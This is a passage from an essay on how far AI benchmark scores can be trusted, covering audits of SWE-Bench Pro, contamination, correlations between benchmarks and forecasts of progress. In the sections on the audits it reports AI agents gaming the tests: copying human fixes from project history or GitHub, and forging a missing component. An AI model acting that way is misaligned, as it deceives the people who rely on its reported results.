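On July 8, 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each of these, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarized the result as about 30% broken and withdrew its recommendation.

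As in Verified, some tests were too strict or enforced requirements missing from the instructions. In other tasks, the instructions pointed to the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space while the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Some tests were also too weak and let incomplete fixes pass.

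### A score of 80% on a test that is 30% broken

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 70%, yet the best model scored 80.3%. This is partly because the "broken" tasks include some with weak tests, which are easier to pass than they should be. The table excludes those tasks and recalculates the ceiling.

| | Agents and researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
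| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Of these, mainly weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Other broken tasks | 170 | 180 |
| Ceiling if the other broken tasks are impossible | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Extra tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | 26 | 36 |

At least 26 to 36 passes are still unexplained, and more if the model failed some sound tasks. A model could have guessed some unstated details, as on Verified, or remembered them. Ganhotra, a software researcher, points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that OpenAI's April announcement of GPT-5.5 included a note about evidence of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro.

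Models could also look the answers up. The test environments contained each project's later history, including the human fix, and in some set-ups agents could also reach the internet. In May, VentureBeat reported on an audit by Datacurve, a startup with a rival benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had copied the fix from the project's history in more than 12% of the runs Datacurve reviewed. Those runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied the fix this way. The sample was small, about 90 runs per model, but others found the same leak. CAIS had to close it before trusting its own results. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June because some models were copying solutions.

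The best measurement of the damage is in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, by Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), from Scale AI's side. They report that one leading model, which they don't name, copied the human fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those solutions held up. The other 114 tasks make up almost 16% of the public set, several times the number needed to explain the puzzle. They also cite another team's repair of the benchmark, in which closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. It is not clear that the model that scored 80.3% copied anything, but copying could explain a score that high.

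### Scale AI's repair

In October 2026, Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2, which is in effect Scale AI's reply to the audits. Its makers reviewed all 731 public tasks using AI agents and 23 engineers, repaired 391 and discarded 89. The engineers spent 404 hours on the work.

These 480 tasks are two-thirds of the set, more than twice OpenAI's share of broken tasks, but the two figures count different things. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the files that run the grading, for example to stop unrelated tests from crashing. For another 141, the tests depended on something missing from the instructions, which is closer to what OpenAI meant by broken.

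The team changed the instructions to state what the tests check, rather than rewriting the tests to match the instructions. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the human fix, then had to solve the task from the new text. If the tests themselves were flawed, the team normally dropped the task. It also blocked agents' access to the project history and the internet. It graded each patch in a fresh copy of the code because a few agents that could not download a component had forged one.

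Claude Opus 5 resolved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%), which is strong evidence that flaws in the tasks caused many earlier failures. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 were ones that no agent the team ran had solved in the old version, and all the leading agents now solve 15 of those 18. The repair also showed how close the benchmark was to saturation, since the best models failed almost nothing once the grading was fair. The team put 51 of the hardest tasks in a separate set, on which 11 systems scored between 52.9% and 98.0%, but even this set does not separate the top four.

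Dan and colleagues concede that their precautions stop models from looking up a fix during the test but not from recalling one seen in training. All the tasks are older than the models, so memorized fixes may still account for part of the 99.4%.

### OpenAI's stake in the audits

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks compare. Anthropic held the record on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI retired it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the audit of SWE-Bench Pro appeared in the same week as OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. SWE-Bench Pro had also been a weak spot for OpenAI. In Artificial Analysis' index, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. Codex's total rose from 65 to 76 after Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with Datacurve's benchmark.

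On the other hand, Latent Space noted that OpenAI was well behind the leader on SWE-Bench Pro when it first recommended the benchmark, so self-interest doesn't easily explain the recommendation. The main findings also have support from outside OpenAI. Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, flagged 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks for overly strict tests, and Scale AI changed most of the benchmark despite having an interest in defending it. Datacurve found in its audit that the tests had rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, though it had a product to promote and used a language model as the judge.

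The exact percentages deserve less trust than the general finding. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its conclusions without saying which tasks it had judged broken, so nobody can check the individual judgments or recalculate a model's score without those tasks.

### Better ways to build the test

Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail." Anyone who publishes a score should also publish what reviewers found, which hidden details the tests assume, what was done about leaks, and a second score on the cleanest tasks. This would have helped readers of Verified scores a great deal, because a list of the 82 flawed tasks would have let them see whether a new record came from the other 418. But it would not have stopped models from learning the answers, and a public list of hidden requirements would end up in training data. Even a clean test soon stops being useful if models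 can already do nearly all of it, as V2 shows.

Keeping the tasks private is the most direct protection against contamination. It did not clearly delay saturation in the study of 60 benchmarks, but only four of those were private. Privacy also makes flaws harder to find. Outsiders discovered many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro by reading the public tasks, but they cannot read the startups' private code. The problem is worse if the company that owns the test also makes the model. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark, and Ganhotra notes that the company disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents or who had checked it. An independent evaluator could reduce these problems by holding the tasks and letting outside auditors inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

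After its second audit, OpenAI called for tests that experienced developers write specifically for AI models. Tests in a pull request check a specific change, and the people involved have often settled its details in a long discussion. Someone writing a task from scratch can make sure the instructions contain everything a solver needs.

Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE, is an example. Epoch AI describes its 113 tasks as original work that nobody has merged into the real projects, with handwritten tests that check what the software does rather than how the code is written. The average solution adds 668 lines of code. When Datacurve released the benchmark in May, GPT-5.5 led with 70% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro, resolved none of the tasks. In its own check, Datacurve found that the tests accepted 0.3% of wrong solutions and rejected 1.1%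 of correct ones.

In a later audit, *Veritas* (2026) removed one piece from the human-written solution to each of 106 DeepSWE tasks. In 36 tasks, the incomplete solution still got full marks. Datacurve's more favorable result can also be true, because it came from patches that agents had submitted, while the audit deliberately looked for gaps. But agents trained against such tests could learn to leave out whatever the tests don't check. Purpose-written tests seem fairer to correct solutions than tests from old pull requests, but they can still be too weak to catch incomplete ones.

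Datacurve also published its tasks, so developers can train on them, as they could on SWE-bench's. Each task takes an expert's time to write, which keeps the set small. With 113 tasks, two models scoring near 60% must differ by about 13 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Artificial Analysis has already changed the tests in its coding index. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three for the current version, including FrontierCode but neither SWE-Bench Pro nor DeepSWE.

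## How well one test score predicts another

A flawed test can still be useful if its scores correlate with the same models' scores on other tests. Someone who knows only a model's GPQA score may want to guess how well it fixes code, and a developer who can afford only cheap tests may want to predict results on expensive ones. Such predictions work fairly well across models of very different strength, but much less well among the few best models of a given month, partly because of saturation.

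### A common factor

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 open models on eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and HumanEval. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds further sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that capture the most of what is left. If the eight tests measured unrelated abilities and had equally spread scores, the first sum would capture about an eighth of the variation, or somewhat more by chance. It captured nearly 80%, and the first three sums together captured about 97%. The first sum was a weighted average of all eight tests, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others.

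The number of factors needed to explain differences in scores depends on the choice of tests and models. Ruan and colleagues cite an analysis by Ilić in which one factor explained 85% of the variation on two leaderboards, and another by Burnell and colleagues in which it took three factors to explain 82% on a different leaderboard.

Ruan and colleagues also tried to predict scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require a model to take many actions in a row. They fitted the relationship on weaker models and tested it on the top tenth, which included GPT-4. The predictions came close to the real scores, which is encouraging, but there were too few held-out models for this to be strong evidence. For both collections, the fit gave significant weight to HumanEval, the short programming test. It also gave substantial weight to MMLU for AgentBench and to GSM8K, the school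 mathematics test, for AgentBoard.

Newer benchmarks also tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared 15 of them and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same field, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different fields. Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair. With five models, only perfect agreement is statistically significant, so the figure for any single pair may be far off, but the median over many pairs is more reliable.

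Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeats the principal component analysis on benchmarks from 2023 or later. The general component accounts for about half of the variation, compared with the 80% that Ruan and colleagues found. This could be because Epoch AI's tests are more varied, ranging from mathematics to video and computer games, or because Epoch AI had to fill gaps in the data with estimates from similar models. When Epoch AI compared its results with random data of the same size, only the general component clearly stood out.

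A common factor found in one organization's collection might reflect its choice of tests. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) offers a check because it builds its own capability measure from different benchmarks. Across 118 model versions, that measure has a correlation of 0.95 with Epoch AI's combined index. The correlation is high partly because versions released over a long period differ so much in strength that any two sensible measures would agree on most of them.

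### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind that combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It puts models and benchmarks on one scale, using the same kind of curve as item response theory but applying it to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A program adjusts all these values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

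The method can compare models that have never taken the same test, and it can estimate a model's score on a test that model hasn't taken. Suppose one model has scores on HellaSwag and MMLU, and another has scores on MMLU and GPQA. The MMLU scores show how far apart the models are, and the second model's GPQA score helps show how hard GPQA is. The method uses both to estimate the first model's GPQA score. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations.

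The data do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units, so Ho and colleagues gave the common-sense test Winogrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts Winogrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 4, it would predict 6% and 80%. The same gap in capability therefore produces a 10-point lead on Winogrande and a 74-point lead on the hypothetical test.

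Epoch AI's public index uses different units, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5 mini, at about 142 on the index, scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test. The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. Before calculating the index, Epoch AI corrects multiple-choice scores for guessing. If it knows what share of a benchmark's items are faulty, it also rescales the scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%.

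Ho and colleagues report that the fitted curves explain about 86% of the variation in scores. The typical error is about ten points, small enough to distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-5 on many tests but far too large to predict which of two leading models will score higher on a particular test.

The result also depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. If it split one benchmark into two similar halves and included both, that benchmark would have twice the influence, even though the models had answered no new questions.

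*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals on the scale come from modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ. Epoch AI intends a ten-point rise to mean the same anywhere on the scale. Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% instead of the curves, and these fitted the scores about equally well, even though the two shapes imply different distances between models near the top and bottom of a test. The objection is therefore sound about distances, but it matters less for predicting which model will score higher, because that needs only the order.

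### Why correlations fall among the best models

Correlations between benchmarks depend heavily on which models the researchers compare. Suppose that scores on test Y rise in a straight line with scores on test X, with some random scatter around the line. If researchers drop the weaker models, the X scores cover a narrower range, while the slope and the scatter stay the same. The line then accounts for less of the variation in Y, and the correlation falls to

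r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among all models, and u is the standard deviation of the X scores among the selected models divided by the standard deviation among all models. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

| Spread of the selected models (u) | Correlation if r = 0.90 | Correlation if r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all models) | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
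| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.2, X explains 81% of the variation in Y among all models but only 15% among the selected ones. A u of 0.2 is realistic. In Ho and colleagues' capability estimates for 17 well-known models, from Claude 2 to GPT-5, the four highest (GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and o4-mini) have about a fifth of the spread of the whole list.

Real benchmarks show the same pattern. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024) finds that two benchmarks can agree well across many models and poorly among the few at the top. Epoch AI gives an example with a much wider range of models. METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test, so high correlations with these measurements are little help in choosing between two current models.

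Saturation reduces the correlation further. Near the ceiling, models that differ in ability get almost the same score, so random error makes up more of the remaining differences. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, but every score carries an independent random error of about one point. If the models' error-free scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on both tests, the correlation is

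20² / (20² + 1²) = 0.998

If both tests are nearly saturated and that standard deviation is only half a point, the correlation is

0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.20

Two tests can measure the same ability and still correlate weakly if one of them is saturated. If the other spreads the same models with a standard deviation of five points, the correlation is about 0.44. A new test can therefore rank the leading models differently from a saturated one without measuring anything new. Developers who introduce a benchmark sometimes present a low correlation with older tests as evidence of a distinct skill, but it is weak evidence unless they have ruled out saturation as the cause.

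The leading models' scores on GPQA Diamond are now so close that their ranking on it is very little help in predicting their ranking on other tests. Across all tested models, whose scores vary much more, the score should still be a good guide to other abilities.

### Old tests in small training runs

HellaSwag is far from saturated for small models, so developers still use it to choose training data. Training a large model on every candidate dataset would be too expensive, so they train a small model on each one and choose the dataset that gives the best score. This works only if the datasets rank in the same order for large models as for small ones.

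In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can predict which training dataset will produce the better large model. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, and three random starting points for each combination. For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, they checked whether the dataset that did better with the smaller models also did better with the billion-parameter models. They call the share of pairs where the results agreed "decision accuracy". Random guessing would get 50%.

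Average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, measured on models with 150 million parameters, correctly predicted which of two training datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model for about 80% of pairs. Each small model took about 2% as much computing to train as a billion-parameter model. None of the eight methods tested for extrapolating a trend from several small sizes gave better decisions for the same amount of computing.

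HellaSwag was one of the harder tests to use because its accuracy scores were nearly useless for choosing a dataset until the small models reached a certain size. Above that size, they became steadily more useful. ARC and MMLU gave reliable decisions with much less computing. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used the same models to compare more benchmarks. The table shows how often results from 150-million-parameter models led to the right choice of dataset for the billion-parameter ones.

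| Benchmark | Using accuracy | Using the probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HumanEval | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% |

The last column uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, regardless of whether the model's top choice is right. This measure can improve before the model starts choosing correctly, which explains why it helps so much on programming and mathematics problems that small models almost never solve.

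Heineman and colleagues' formula applies the same measure to the small and large models, so some of the gain may come from an easier target. Magnusson and colleagues avoided this problem by using probabilities for the small models and ordinary accuracy for the large ones. Decisions based on HellaSwag, MMLU, ARC and HumanEval were still more than 80% correct, even though the small models used only 0.01% of the large model's compute. HellaSwag's items evidently contain useful information that accuracy leaves out.

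Heineman and colleagues trace unreliable decisions to two properties of a benchmark. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score fluctuates over the last stages of its training, also divided by the average. Neither predicted decision accuracy well by itself, but the ratio of signal to noise correlated with it at 0.79. On HellaSwag, scores fluctuated little, but models trained on different data also scored very close together. The ratio does not explain every result. For the billion-parameter models, it was slightly higher on HellaSwag than on MMLU (11.8 against 9.8), although HellaSwag led to worse decisions at the smaller size.

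A shorter test can work better. When Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 MMLU subjects, out of 57, with the highest signal-to-noise ratios, decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points. They suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with many known errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance would give about seven, so the link is only suggestive.

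A larger model's score was easier to predict on HellaSwag than on MMLU. Using models of up to a billion parameters, the researchers predicted the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model with a relative error of 1.4% on HellaSwag and 4.3% on MMLU. A test that is good for predicting scores can still be poor for choosing data, because when datasets lead to nearly the same score, that score is easy to predict but doesn't show which dataset is better.

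These experiments support continued use of HellaSwag in small training runs, particularly when it is scored by probabilities instead of accuracy. But the figures for individual tests show only that a small model's HellaSwag result predicts a larger model's, not that the chosen data would also make a model better at programming or science. A billion parameters is also tiny compared with leading models, so the order of the datasets could change again at larger sizes.

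### Comparing the old tests with the new ones

No published study appears to compare how well HellaSwag, MMLU, GPQA and SWE-bench predict the same outcome for the same models. The scores needed for such a study are scarce because developers of leading models stopped reporting HellaSwag at about the time they began reporting SWE-bench Verified, and the small models still tested on HellaSwag would solve almost nothing on SWE-bench. The partial comparisons mostly cover GPQA and SWE-bench.

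In Epoch AI's principal component analysis, GPQA Diamond has the largest weight in the general component, 0.30, and SWE-bench Verified has 0.23. The squares of all the weights add up to 1, so even GPQA accounts for only 9% of the total, and SWE-bench for about 5%. A weight also depends on how widely scores on a test are spread, so these figures are only a rough guide to how closely each test follows the general component. HellaSwag and MMLU are missing because the analysis starts with benchmarks from 2023.

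Epoch AI also found that individual benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.90 with its index, with correlations ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. Some correlation is expected because the benchmarks are inputs to the index.

Ho and colleagues ran a fairer test by predicting METR's estimates of models' time horizons, which are not part of their index. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the software tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The researchers fitted a line to about 60% of the models METR had measured and checked its predictions on the rest. They report R², the share of variation in the time horizons that the predictions explained.

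| Predictor | R² on held-out models |
|---|---|
| Combined capability estimate | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Below 0 |

A negative R² means that the predictions were worse than predicting the average for every model. Oddly, questions about chemistry and physics predicted performance on software tasks better than a test of software repair did. But a benchmark needed only five models in common with METR's data to enter the comparison, and some of those went into fitting the line. With so few left for checking, one or two unusual models could sharply lower R². FrontierMath's R² of 0.97 is also doubtful because it rests on about ten models. The combined estimate had about twice as many models as most single tests, which makes its 0.85 more trustworthy.

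The comparison gives some reason to prefer GPQA to a typical single benchmark, and a stronger reason to prefer a combination of benchmarks to either one. Ho and colleagues do not single out a result for HellaSwag or MMLU, so the comparison cannot show whether newer tests predict better than older ones.

### Where coding agents depart from the common factor

Some of SWE-bench's disagreement with other tests is systematic. Ho and colleagues compared models' actual scores with scores predicted from each model's general capability. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers take this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google on images.

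Epoch AI found a similar pattern in the variation that remained after the general component. The next component was only borderline statistically significant. It gives positive weights to office work, computer use and a factory-building game, and negative weights to video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". SWE-bench Verified is not among the tests with the largest weights, so the component reflects work as an agent more than code repair.

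An unsuitable scaffold can also make a model seem worse at code than its general capability implies. GPQA needs no scaffold, so this error doesn't affect its scores.

Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for why most scores rise together despite such differences. In the "deep" explanation, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both would produce the same strong common factor, but benchmark scores would be a good guide to performance on a task that no developer has prepared for only if the deep explanation is right. Epoch AI regards Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since strength in agentic work did not bring equal strength in advanced mathematics.

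To check whether developers' attention was inflating some scores, Ho and colleagues estimated capability separately from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and benchmarks they had not. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against a large effect from training for particular tests. It is less informative about the contingent explanation, because developers may work on mathematics or coding in general and so raise scores on both reported and unreported benchmarks.

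*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after giving every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark. Rankings of the released models on one benchmark were a poor guide to their rankings on another, but the rankings agreed much better after fine-tuning. Much of the original disagreement apparently came from some models being better prepared than others for a particular kind of test. This supports the idea of a common underlying ability, at least in how well models learn a new task from examples. But people normally use models as released, so uneven preparation affects the performance they get. Anyone choosing a model to repair software should give more weight to a recent, sound coding test than to a general index, even if equal training would change the models' order.

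## Whether scores forecast later models and real work

People use benchmark scores to make two kinds of forecast. Some extend the trend in past scores to predict how later models will do on the same test. Others take a high score as a sign that a model will be useful at work. Either forecast can be right when the other is wrong. For example, SWE-bench Verified scores could rise as predicted while programmers who use the models work no faster, or a model could change programming years earlier than the trend suggested.

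### Why a straight line fails near the ceiling

A straight line through rising scores eventually passes 100%, which no model can score. Forecasters therefore usually convert each score to log-odds before drawing the line. If p is the score as a fraction, the conversion, called the logit, is

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The logit has no upper limit, so a line through logits can keep rising. Starting from 50%, one-unit steps give scores of 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Each step multiplies the ratio of passes to failures by about 2.7 but adds fewer percentage points than the one before. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-curve of the kind used in item response theory.

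If some items are broken, the highest possible score may be c, a fraction less than 1. The forecaster then fits the line to ln( p / (c − p) ), and the S-curve levels off at c.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 wants to predict the best score on SWE-bench Verified for July 2026. GPT-4o scored 33.2% in August 2024, and the best score 16 months later was 80.9%. A straight line through these scores rises by 2.98 points a month and reaches 101.8% in July, which is impossible. A straight line through their logits rises from −0.70 to 1.44, or 0.134 a month, and reaches 2.38 in July, which corresponds to a score of 91.5%.

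The table adds a second starting point, OpenAI's score of 71.7% for o3 at the end of 2024, and two lower ceilings. The 83.6% ceiling comes from OpenAI's February 2026 audit, and the 95% ceiling is the top of the range that SWE-bench's creators suggested.

| Method | Forecast from GPT-4o's 33.2% | Forecast from o3's 71.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 101.8% | 86.3% |
| Logit, ceiling of 100% | 91.5% | 85.1% |
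| Logit, ceiling of 95% | 89.5% | 84.7% |
| Logit, ceiling of 83.6% | 83.1% | 82.5% |

Claude Opus 5 actually scored 96.0%. The ordinary logit from the earlier starting point gave the closest forecast, and every lower ceiling made the forecast worse. OpenAI's figure was an estimate of how high a model could score legitimately, but a forecaster has to predict the scores developers will publish, including any points models gain by remembering answers.

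The choice of starting point affected the forecast about as much as the choice of formula. Progress on the test was slow in 2025 and fast in early 2026, so a forecaster who used only 2025 scores would have been at least ten points too low with any of the S-curves. A real forecaster would use more than two scores but would still have to choose how far back to look.

### Forecasts made in advance

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted SWE-bench Verified scores for early 2026. They worked in two steps:

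1. They fitted a straight line to the leading models' release dates and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.
2. They fitted an S-curve that converts a model's rating into a benchmark score, with a ceiling of 100%.

The ratings have no maximum, so the straight line in the first step can continue indefinitely. The researchers tested six methods on 38 existing models, fitting each to older models and checking it on newer ones. Their two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for an S-curve fitted directly to release dates.

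The forecast for the best agents in January 2026 was 87%. The best score was 80.9%, six points lower but well within the typical error. The best agents were also expected to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The record was still 80.9% in February but had reached 93.9% by April, so the central estimate was almost exact, though an interval nearly two years wide suggests some luck.

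Their other forecast, for models in a plain scaffold without special tuning, was 54%, and they did not expect such models to reach 90% until January 2028. The closest comparison is Vals AI's runs with the simple mini-SWE-agent scaffold, in which two models from late 2025 scored 76.4%. The comparison is rough because Pimpale and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 messages. But Vals AI had measured 97.0% by September 2026, probably with the same scaffold, so the 90% forecast seems to have been more than a year too late. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for reasoning models, which can use extra computing time even in a plain scaffold.

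Epoch AI checked the accuracy of another set of forecasts, from a survey of 421 people by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Around the end of 2024, respondents predicted the best scores AI would reach by the end of 2025. The tests included Cybench, which has tasks from cybersecurity competitions; OSWorld, which tests simple computer use; and RE-Bench, which has open-ended machine-learning problems scored on a scale where human experts' performance is 1.

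| Benchmark | Score when forecast, after o3 | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for end of 2025 | Actual, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | none | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

SWE-bench Verified was the only test on which either group forecast scores that were too high. Some respondents argued that scores rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve, and that developers were working specifically to raise this one. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled that they proved wrong. It doubted that faulty tasks had kept scores near 80%, since models had collectively solved 87% of the tasks. Scores passed 90% a few months later, which supports Epoch AI's doubt unless the models had memorized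 solutions.

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. The worst miss was on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a program can check. In August 2025, Todd forecast a best score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year earlier.

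Todd gives two main reasons. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so many of the forecasts assumed a pace between the old and the new. Second, Todd had been thinking in percentage points rather than ratios. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and the two rises are 0.71 and 0.81 units on the logit scale.

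An S-curve forecast of FrontierMath scores would have depended on whether the starting score included o3. The best score at the end of 2024 was 2% before OpenAI announced o3 and 24% after. A straight line on the logit scale from 24% to the score of 40.7% a year later predicts 55% for September 2026, while a line starting from 2% predicts 91%, close to the actual 94%. The logit scale keeps forecasts below 100%, but a forecaster cannot use it to tell whether one surprising result marks a lasting change of pace.

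### Old tests and new ones

These records don't clearly show that newer tests are easier to forecast. The HellaSwag extrapolation, which estimated that human-level accuracy would take 10⁹ GPU-hours, proved inaccurate within two months. The errors on SWE-bench Verified were small by comparison, at six or seven points. But Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a much newer test, was already 62 points too low with three months left in the forecast period.

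The errors are also in different units, because the HellaSwag forecast was about the amount of computing needed, while the later ones were about scores on a given date. A fair comparison would need the same people to forecast old and new tests over the same length of time, starting from similar scores. The FrontierMath forecasts show how much these conditions matter. The survey's median forecast for one year ahead was less than a point off, while Todd's, made later and for a later date, missed badly.

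Scores also become easier to forecast once a test has stopped being useful. For example, next year's best model will probably score above 95% on SWE-bench Verified, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how much better the model will be.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's time horizons have no fixed maximum. The usual version is set at 50% success, so a horizon of five hours means the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take skilled people five hours. The model may finish them much faster.

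METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it then fits a logit line to task length t:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = a − b · ln(t)

P is the model's chance of success. The line crosses 50% where ln(t) = a/b, so the horizon is exp(a/b). METR also publishes a shorter horizon for 80% success.

METR (2026) found that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. Forecasters have still tended to guess too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

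Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but one measurement was not enough to show that. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model came out two and a half months after its predecessor, and at the old doubling time, the horizon would have grown from 5 hours to about 6.5, which is inside that interval. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to be hard for the newest models, and people had never been timed on some of the longest. Time horizons have no upper limit, but the length of the tasks in any set does, and METR described even its enlarged set as nearly saturated in February 2026.

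METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The article also gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. That is shorter than METR's long-run figure, but it would fit the faster pace since 2024 that Todd describes.

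Statisticians have more confidence in the growth rate than in the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

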